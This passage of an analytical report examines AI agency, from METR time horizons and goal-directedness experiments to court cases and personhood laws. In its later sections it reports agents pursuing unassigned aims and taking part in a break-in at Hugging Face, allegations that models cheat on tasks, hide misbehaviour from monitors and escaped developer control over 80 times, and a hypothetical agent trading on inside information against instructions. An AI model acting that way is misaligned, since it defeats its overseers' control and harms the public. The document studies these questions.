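*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes such systems by four properties. They keep going over long periods and accumulate experience, they decide when to act instead of only answering requests, they pursue goals, and they work in open environments that include people and other agents. Older systems had some of these properties, but a general-purpose system with all four is new. Willison's coding system had most of these properties, but it didn't decide when to act, because it started in response to a prompt from Willison.

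The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an agent at any moment by its model's weights (θ) and the "scaffold" of software and instructions around the model (Σ). The agent's behavior depends on both, which supports treating the running system as the agent, rather than the weights alone.

### How long a task they can finish

The usual measure of how much these systems can do alone comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes.

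*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates up to February 2026. METR published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a human about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

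| Model | Date | Human time for tasks it can complete |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 (METR's update) | About a work week |

If a work week is 40 hours, task length has grown 4,800-fold in about four years. But the recent figures are rough. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long those would take a person. The November update added longer tasks.

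Inside companies, the tasks that agents can finish alone are much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. If success falls steadily as tasks get longer, the length at which OpenAI's agents succeed half the time is at most about four hours. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

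In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real work, because their tasks are tidy and a program can check the answers. Naam seems right about the size of the gap, although the two measures, which both show fast growth, are not strictly comparable.

Models are also weaker when the work requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for the kind of autonomy that philosophers call self-governance, because deciding whether a job is worth doing requires judgement, and nobody can check the answer automatically.

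The time horizons are evidence against one of the five kinds of dependence on people, direction while running. A week of programming involves thousands of design choices, and if no person makes them, it is hard to say that people are directing the work as it happens. Length alone is no evidence of agency, since a weather simulation can run for weeks without deciding anything. The time horizons also don't show that a system chose its goal, because a person assigned the task in every one of these tests.

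### Scales instead of yes or no

Many researchers now describe how much agency a system has, and of what kind, instead of asking whether it is an agent. Dung proposes five dimensions of agency in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024) and says that plain chatbots lack even minimal autonomy and efficacy. The other entries in this table apply Dung's definitions to a plain chatbot and to a coding system like Willison's.

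| Dimension | Plain chatbot | Coding system |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal-directedness:** seeking certain states and restoring them after a disturbance | Minimal | More than minimal, since it repaired its own faults |
| **Autonomy:** starting by itself, and relying on what it has learned | None, since it waits for a prompt | Needs a prompt to start, then continues for hours |
| **Efficacy:** affecting the world without anyone's help | None, since a person has to act on its text | Low, since it changes files itself but not the physical world |
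| **Planning:** making decisions that depend on one another over time | Little, since it carries nothing over to the next conversation | Considerable within one job |
| **Intentionality:** acting for reasons that it can reflect on | Doubtful | Doubtful |

On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another, without qualification, if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. By that rule, the coding system has more agency than the chatbot. It can't be ranked against a cat, which starts things by itself and acts on the physical world but can't plan a piece of software.

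Goal-directedness is the basic dimension. A robot that moves at random might start by itself and knock things over, but Dung would not call it an agent. The lower level requires only that describing the system as having a goal is useful, as Dennett proposed. At the higher level, a system separately represents how good an outcome would be and which actions lead to it, and combines the two to choose what to do. A system that acts from habit, by contrast, has learned only that certain actions tend to have good results.

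Psychologists test whether an animal is acting for a reward or from habit by making the reward worthless. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food and then becomes sick of that food will stop pressing if it was acting for the food, but will carry on if pressing was a habit. A user could test a coding system in a similar way by saying, halfway through the job, that the game it is building no longer has to work on phones. If the system was checking the phone layout for the sake of the result, it should stop taking screenshots at phone width.

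On Dung's account, a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, has diminished agency because they have little efficacy. Dung accepts this awkward consequence. Dung also assumes from the start that machines could be agents, because an account that excluded them could not describe the differences between them. That is reasonable for comparing machines, but the scale can't be used to persuade someone who denies that any machine acts.

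Willison's system looks more like a full agent on Chai and Railton's list of seven basic capacities than on Dung's list of dimensions. Chai and Railton's list omits Dung's most demanding dimension, acting for reasons that one can reflect on. They put self-reflection in a further group, along with communication, memory of particular events, and controlling one's behaviour by norms. Their basic list gives more weight to learning, which they define as comparing what happened with what one expected and revising the expectation. Willison's system did something like this when the screenshot contained no raccoon, though it would not have carried the lesson into its next job.

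Neither scale sets a score at which a system's conduct counts as its own, so two people could agree on every entry in the table and still disagree about whether the coding system or Willison made the game.

### Whether models try as hard as they can

A system may do a job badly because it can't do better or because it isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities it has for the goal it has been given, and calculate it as

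(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

A score of 1 means that the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

The tasks used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 percent. For an 8-centimetre block, that is 0.8 centimetres, and averaging 16 measurements reduces it to 0.2. A tower of two random blocks is 15 centimetres high on average. If a model's measuring skill would let it reach 17 centimetres and it reaches only 16.5, it has gained 1.5 of the possible 2 centimetres over that average, so it scores 0.75.

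The researchers also gave each model the parts of the job separately, such as estimating the height of one block, to find out what it could do. In harder versions, the model had to build two towers as close in height as possible, while the program sometimes changed the model's moves at random or inserted passages from Wikipedia. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025. Each model did each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

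Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so.

We would call that laziness or weakness of will in a person. It could also mean that the written reasoning had little effect on what the model did next. Everitt and colleagues note that training may also have given the models competing goals, such as finishing quickly. A low score would then show that a model was balancing several aims, not that it had less agency.

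The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks, and mostly in the same order on a test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. This suggests that effort is a fairly stable trait of a model and does not simply depend on the prompt. But all the tasks involved blocks, and the models, which are all now out of date, ran with very little software around them. Everitt and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which often made up the program's replies instead of waiting for them.

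### A measure of goals that ignores their source

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's test into a numerical score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better we can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it has a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, there is cheese on one side, and the mouse goes to the cheese 90 percent of the time. A forecaster who thinks that it moves at random gives each direction a probability of one half. The measure scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so this forecaster always scores log₂ 0.5, or −1 bit. A second forecaster assumes that the mouse is after the cheese but sometimes makes mistakes, and gives the cheese side a probability of 0.9. The average score is then

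0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ −0.47 bits.

The second forecaster does better by about 0.53 bits, and this difference is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 1 bit, the maximum with two options, and one that went each way equally often would score 0. The mouse in the paper finds the cheese 80 percent of the time and scores about 0.28 bits. The method is called "maximum entropy" because the second forecaster's prediction assumes the most random behavior that gets the cheese as often as the mouse does, to avoid assuming anything beyond the goal.

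The score does not depend on who set the goal or whether the goal matters to the system. If a child programs a toy car to drive to the cheese and it succeeds 90 percent of the time, the car also scores 0.53 bits. A high score for a coding system would therefore show only that the system reliably pursues its goals, and would be no evidence against Popa's view that those goals belong to people.

In experiments with a simulated agent crossing a small grid, the score fell toward zero as the researchers made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming for it. By the same reasoning, a working game is much better evidence of a goal than a grammatical sentence is, because very few sequences of commands would produce a working game by accident.

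The result also depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score if its "goal" is to do what it does. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would not be very informative. For a coding system, a researcher would have to choose an outcome outside the text, such as whether the program runs. Unlike Everitt's measure, theirs can't distinguish a mouse that doesn't care about the cheese from one with a poor sense of smell.

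### Whether models have stable preferences

A system with preferences of its own must choose consistently even when nobody has given it a goal. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of about 500 and tested whether a single scale of values could explain the answers. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The researchers found that larger and more capable models had more coherent preferences.

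Other researchers doubt that such answers reveal anything stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) studied attempts to measure models' cultural values with surveys and found that the answers varied a great deal with how they presented the questions. Forced choices can also mislead, because a model with no preference between two outcomes still has to pick one, and a slight tendency to favour the first option can then look like a preference.

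The two findings are compatible, because a model may answer consistently while the questions keep the same form and differently when the form changes. People's preferences also depend somewhat on wording, but an apparent preference that disappears with a small change of format is a poor explanation of what a system does over several hours. Even a stable preference in a questionnaire might not affect behaviour. A better test would be whether a coding system gave up part of its assigned task to get something it had said it preferred.

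Some later work also looks inside the models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with other goals may behave helpfully because that serves those goals, so good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as models become more capable. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervening in a system, much as in the experiment with the Othello model, to test whether it really stores a goal or only appears to have one. If researchers changed the state that supposedly stored the goal, and the system then pursued the new goal by suitable means, that would be good evidence that the state had been guiding it.

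### Who contributed what

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch reported the release that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, and Zvi Mowshowitz described how the model had worked in *New Math from OpenAI*. The contributions were roughly these:

- Earlier mathematicians developed the theory that the model learned from.
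- OpenAI's staff built and trained the model, gave it about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and decided to publish the results.
- The model found the arguments and wrote the manuscripts, which solved or made progress on 372 problems, about 9 percent of the number it had received.
- The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

People chose what to work on, and the model worked out how to do it. In mathematics, the credit for a proof normally goes to whoever finds it. Andrew Wiles is credited with proving Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, although Pierre de Fermat stated it in the seventeenth century. A single prompt that states a problem doesn't contain the solution, so nobody at OpenAI proved these results the way Wiles proved Fermat's theorem.

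That doesn't make the model an agent in its own right. When a computer program finds a large prime number, we still credit the discovery to the people running it. The comparison is imperfect because those people understand the search procedure, whereas nobody wrote down a procedure for solving 372 different problems. But the model did not choose the problems, and the company answered for the sign error.

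OpenAI's staff said that most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Post-training and safety staff credited people with all the main ideas, though models helped to carry them out. Some pre-training staff had developed ideas together with the company's coding agent, and one said that the agent had suggested important ones. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16. Nobody can direct 16 agents step by step, so these researchers must mostly have been choosing tasks and judging results.

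The agents' contributions are harder to separate from people's on Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026. Only AI agents were supposed to post there, while people could read. Some posts about machine consciousness and new religions attracted wide attention because readers took them as signs that the agents had interests of their own.

Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that people can connect to any language model. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes how OpenClaw keeps an agent's identity, memory and personality in text files outside the model. The owner can edit these files, and the agent may shorten the record of its past when that record gets too long. A post may therefore reflect the model's training, the owner's description of the character, the agent's summary of what it did last week, other posts it has read, or a direct instruction from the owner.

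Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to look for direct instructions from people. OpenClaw wakes its agents at regular intervals, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular times, and a person who steps in disrupts the pattern. Li examined six widely shared episodes and traced none of them to a clearly autonomous agent. Three began with accounts whose irregular timing suggested human involvement. One account had a mixed pattern, and two had posted too little to classify.

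This is good evidence against treating the most famous posts as spontaneous, but timing reveals only some kinds of influence. If an owner described the agent as a prophet in its personality file and then left it alone for a month, its posts would appear on schedule, but the religion would still be largely the owner's idea. But an irregular post might contain something the owner never thought of, if the owner only told the agent to write something interesting. Even with a complete record of who typed what, people could disagree about how much of a post came from the agent.

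Records of other cases show more clearly that an aim did not come from an instruction. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in a July evaluation had pursued aims nobody had assigned them. This fits LawZero's argument that training can produce goals nobody chose, though it doesn't show that the aims were the agents' own.

### Sceptics about agent systems

*Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework* (2025) grants that describing AI systems as agents is useful, but warns that it can mislead people about how language models work. Two other papers make more specific objections, one about whether there is a stable agent at all and the other about how much of its agency comes from the software around the model.

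Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that we must be able to say what something is before we can ask whether it plans or reasons. We must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings and recognise it as the same agent from one moment to the next and after it restarts. Its descriptions and actions must not contradict one another. A human body usually meets these conditions without effort, and a company meets them through stable institutions such as the law.

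Perrier and Bennett think language models make all this uncertain. They cite the lack of memory between calls, the random sampling and the sensitivity to wording. They also point out that everything reaches a model as text, so it responds to descriptions of things and not to the things themselves. Adding a memory helps, but they think the agent's apparent persistence then depends on how somebody selects and summarises the record.

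With OpenClaw, it can be hard to say what counts as the same agent. If an owner keeps an agent's files but replaces its model with another company's, the agent has the same name and stored memories, but it may write differently and make different decisions. If the owner instead copies the files and starts two agents, each has an equal claim to be the original. These problems don't normally arise for people.

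These problems matter a great deal if we want to hold an agent to a promise or blame it for what it did last month. They matter less to whether it is acting now, as the example of Leonard in *Memento* suggests. The system in Willison's case had a single record from start to finish and used it to correct its mistakes. Perrier and Bennett could reply that even one job has no clear boundary, because it may involve helper models and outside services. That objection is stronger, and a memory file doesn't answer it. Perrier and Bennett don't oppose using such systems, but they recommend measuring how stable each one is before and after deployment.

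Xing, Deng and Hou (2026), in *Critique of Agent Model*, distinguish "agentic" systems, whose abilities come from workflows that engineers built around them, from "agentive" systems, whose abilities come from within. They argue that real agency requires a system's goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning to all be internal to it.

Willison's system would fall short of this, since people supplied its goal and standing instructions, and it learned nothing lasting from the job. In a passage Downes (2026) quotes, the paper calls for "continuous and endogenous" learning, in which a system updates its weights from both real experience and situations it simulates. Xing and colleagues propose a design that can learn this way and also has goals at several levels, an identity that changes over time, and a part that learns to regulate the rest.

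It is less clear why these things have to be inside the model. The agent is most plausibly the whole running system, which already includes the harness and the memory files. People also rely on things outside their heads, such as diaries, deadlines and colleagues. Even a person's sense of being a self may begin with other people. *Autoreflection*, following the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, notes that adults name children, speak to them and hold them accountable as selves before the children have developed a self.

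A diary still differs from a system prompt, because people usually choose to keep a diary and can stop. The system's ability to change the arrangement seems to be what matters, wherever the parts are. A coding system that rewrote its own standing instructions because they kept causing mistakes would have more control over itself than one with the same instructions fixed in its weights.

Putting a goal inside the model doesn't make it the system's own either. Anthropic trained Claude to be helpful, so that aim is already in the weights, and Popa would say it belongs to Anthropic. She could say the same of the design in *Critique of Agent Model*, since engineers would choose its first goals and decide how it may revise them. To be a counterexample, a system would have to reject its original aims for reasons of its own, which Hakli and Mäkelä doubt a robot can do. None of the experiments on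 goal-directedness tested for this, because they all defined success as reaching a goal the researchers had chosen.

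## How courts and lawmakers have assigned responsibility, 2024 to 2026

A court has to decide who, if anyone, pays for the harm an AI system causes, even if philosophers leave open whose goals the system pursues. So far, courts and lawmakers have mostly assigned responsibility to companies, without deciding whether the system itself acted.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that computers were opening a "responsibility gap". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, the more complex computers become and the less people can control them, the less we can reasonably hold people responsible for what the computers do. Most accounts of responsibility require that a person had some control over the outcome, could have known what might happen, and acted freely.

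In the earlier example, a toy robot taught itself to run around a flat and injured a child. Its engineers acted freely, but they didn't control its route and couldn't have known exactly how it would learn to move. The parents only switched it on. The robot's movement caused the injury, but blaming a toy would be silly.

One response to the gap is to trace responsibility back to the people who designed, deployed or used the machine. Popa takes this view, and thinks the gap appears only when the analysis leaves out human goals and institutions. The other response is to give the machine some standing of its own, so that it can be held responsible for the harm, at least by paying for it.

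Tracing responsibility to people is easier than Matthias's argument suggests, because people can be at fault for not knowing something. The encyclopedia describes a programmer who released a computer worm, a program that copies itself, and was surprised by how fast it spread. Worms were new at the time, so it was debatable whether this was negligent, but nobody would accept the excuse today. A company that releases a learning system in 2026 can hardly claim it didn't know that such systems do unexpected things. The responsibility gap can therefore shrink as people learn what to expect, even if the machines become harder to predict.

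Under strict liability, a company can owe damages even if it was not careless. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, describes a proposal to treat chatbots as consumer products and make their providers liable for injuries even if the providers took all reasonable care. Under such a law, a court could decide who pays without finding anyone at fault. The bill was still in committee in mid-November.

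### The airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that travellers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after their trip, within 90 days of the ticket being issued. But it also linked to a page stating that the airline gave no such reductions after travel. Moffatt bought two flights, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the reduction within days. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused to pay, pointing to the link.

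Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. According to the decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity "responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline had to take reasonable care over all the information there, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02.

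The result in Moffatt's case didn't depend on whether chatbots can act. Air Canada's argument also covered its human staff, and it would have failed for them too, because employers are generally liable for what their staff tell customers at work. If a clerk had given Moffatt the same wrong advice, the airline would have owed the same money, even though the clerk had clearly acted.

The case also shows little about language models in particular. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and Moffatt consulted the chatbot nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a comment also called *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) described the decision as an incremental development of older law about pre-programmed tools.

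### Software that makes contracts

Some of that older law concerns "electronic agents". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, uses this term for programs that can start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing what they do. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if no person knows about it. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also recognises these contracts, provided the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract binds.

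If a restaurant's stock program orders 40 litres of cooking oil from a supplier's program while both owners are asleep, the owners still have a contract, and the restaurant owes the money. The programs are not parties to the contract. The official commentary on the 1999 act calls an electronic agent a tool of the person who uses it, with "no independent volition of its own". Despite its name, an electronic agent is not an agent under the general law of agency, which defines an agent as a person who acts on someone else's behalf.

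The commentary acknowledges that this reasoning might become outdated. It says the act assumes programs that stay within their preset programming, but that artificial intelligence might produce some that act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. The remark about volition therefore partly described the software of 1999. But the rule that the user is bound doesn't depend on the program lacking volition, since a restaurant is also bound when its human manager, who has volition, orders the oil.

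A system that goes well beyond its task might strain the rule. If the owner asks a language model to order oil and it signs a five-year lease on a deep fryer, it seems harsh to bind the owner just for starting the program. If a human manager had signed the lease, a court would ask whether the manager had, or reasonably appeared to have, the authority to do so. A court could ask the same about the system without deciding whether the system had made a choice.

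### Laws against AI personhood

A legal person is anything that can have legal rights and duties, for example by owning property or being a party to a lawsuit. No AI system is a legal person under current US law, and four states have passed statutes to prevent AI systems from becoming legal persons.

Idaho was the first state to rule out legal personhood for AI, in 2022. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) also excludes "environmental elements", nonhuman animals and inanimate objects, but lets companies keep the status they already had. In 2023, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* excluded much the same things from the state's definition of a person. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise personhood in AI, land, plants, weather or astronomical objects. Tennessee followed in April 2026. According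 to FastDemocracy's summary, it excluded AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in its statutes.

In September, AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counted these four laws and similar bills in 12 states since 2022. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed one such bill by 94 votes to 2 in March. That bill was not among the four that had become law. The laws have little immediate effect, since AI systems had no legal rights to lose, and mainly stop judges from recognising such rights.

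None of this implies that AI systems don't act. Three of the four statutes also deny personhood to animals, but a dog in Idaho can still bite someone, even though its owner pays for the injury. Granting personhood doesn't imply a mind either. Idaho treats companies as persons without having decided whether they are agents with views of their own, as List argues, and New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017.

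Some newer bills make claims about AI minds. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would declare AI systems "non-sentient" for all purposes under state law. A legislature can tell courts how to treat a system, but passing a law can't change whether the system feels anything.

The sponsors also want to stop people from shifting blame onto machines. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, told NPR that "it is the human responsible before the court" (Kaste, 2026, *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI*). But a ban on personhood doesn't settle which human an injured person should sue. In November, Ohio lawmakers were considering fines for developers whose models encourage self-harm or violence. News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* reports that Claggett said at the time that the developers weren't the problem, because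 the harm came generations down the line from them and was "a bot acting".

California's Assembly Bill 316, a 2025 law, prevents a developer from defending a lawsuit by claiming that its AI caused the harm autonomously (Random Lengths News, *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI*, 2025). The law doesn't require anyone to deny that the AI acted autonomously.

### The suits against OpenAI

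On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Idaho, sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports their allegations that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage people to harm themselves or others. The states base their legal claims on the company's conduct, alleging that it designed the chatbot to be too agreeable and misled consumers about its safety. They want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. OpenAI points to its parental controls and other protections for young users.

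California's suit, filed on 16 November, is more relevant to agent systems. It concerns the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during the evaluation in which METR found agents pursuing aims that nobody had assigned. The state alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 parties that the state may name later. The state could not have sued the agents, because they are not legal persons, so its choice of defendants is not evidence of what it thinks the agents are.

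The attorney general, Rob Bonta, describes the models much as one would describe wrongdoers. The complaint alleges that they "cheat on tasks", hide their misbehaviour from monitors and carry out cyberattacks, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Yet Bonta dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed OpenAI's culture, the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports. OpenAI has written that highly capable agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

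These statements are compatible because Bonta's case requires only that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack and failed to prevent it. Similarly, a firm that knowingly hires a reckless driver can be to blame for a crash the driver causes.

Whether OpenAI could have foreseen what happened in July is a matter of evidence. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If many of these incidents happened before July, it would be hard to claim a responsibility gap, because OpenAI would have known that it could lose control of its agents. OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened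 its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

### Whether a system should answer for anything

Companies are harder to hold responsible under criminal law, because serious crimes usually require a guilty mind. In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a man who had allegedly consulted ChatGPT to plan a mass shooting. Uthmeier said that if a person had been on the other end of the screen, prosecutors would have charged them with murder. But it is possible that nobody at OpenAI intended to help with a shooting and that ChatGPT can't intend anything.

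The legal scholar Lawrence Solum told Kaste that the law could easily make AI systems "limited-purpose legal persons" that own shares and can be sued, but Solum opposes holding today's models criminally liable because they lack the capacities of a moral being. This distinction is sensible because owing damages requires only money and a court that will order the payment, not the ability to bear commitments, which Keshet considers necessary for moral responsibility.

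The strongest argument for holding an AI system itself responsible for harm involves an agent that disobeys. Suppose an investment fund tells an agent system to trade lawfully, but the system trades on inside information. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, thinks courts may have to distinguish such a system's actions from its user's, as they do when employees break company rules to commit a crime. AI Frontiers adds that it could be hard to prove that any particular person or company was at fault. A system that owned property could pay for the damage. If it also needed money or computing power to pursue its goals, the threat of losing those resources might give it a reason to obey the law, whether or not it was conscious.

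But the fund might put only $10,000 in the system's account. If the system then caused losses of $1 million, its victims would recover 1 percent, and the fund would deny liability for the rest. Lawmakers could prevent this by keeping the fund liable for the full amount, but then the victims would gain little from being able to sue the system as well.

The argument about incentives is also weak for present systems. A fine is meant to change the offender's later behaviour, but a coding agent that exists for only one job will not act again afterwards. Its maker can retrain the underlying model without a court giving the model any legal status. AI Frontiers concedes that fines influence companies through people in them who fear prison or lawsuits, and an AI system contains no such people.

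It is also unclear what a court would punish. Forrest asks how anyone could put a model on trial when it is distributed across the cloud. Shutting down the running system that made the illegal trades would leave the same model working for other funds, while deleting the model would also end thousands of unrelated jobs it was doing. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, think the latest systems are worse candidates for personhood because they are swarm-like, and argue that granting it would be disastrous.

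Constantinescu and Kaptein (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps, LLMs & Organisations*, give a reason to think that organisations often don't need to hold a machine responsible. They connect responsibility gaps to the older problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody seems responsible for it. They argue that responsibility depends on how people and systems at different levels of an organisation interact, and that more interaction can increase responsibility instead of diluting it.

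Suppose an insurer uses a language model to draft letters about claims, and one letter wrongly refuses to pay for an operation. The clerk who approved it had to check 300 drafts in an eight-hour shift, or one every 96 seconds. A manager set that quota, somebody chose the model, and somebody else may have ignored complaints about earlier letters. Each could have made the mistake less likely, and knew or should have known what the others were doing. If we looked only at the clerk and the model, we would miss these people and might conclude that nobody was to blame.

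This won't always find someone to blame, because everyone involved may have behaved reasonably. The insurer can still be made to pay. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, an essay by researchers who studied the state bills, notes that the law can already hold several parties responsible for the same harm. For today's language models, that seems better than suing the software. AI Frontiers largely agrees but opposes permanent bans, on the grounds that the answer may differ for future agents with lasting goals and resources of their own.
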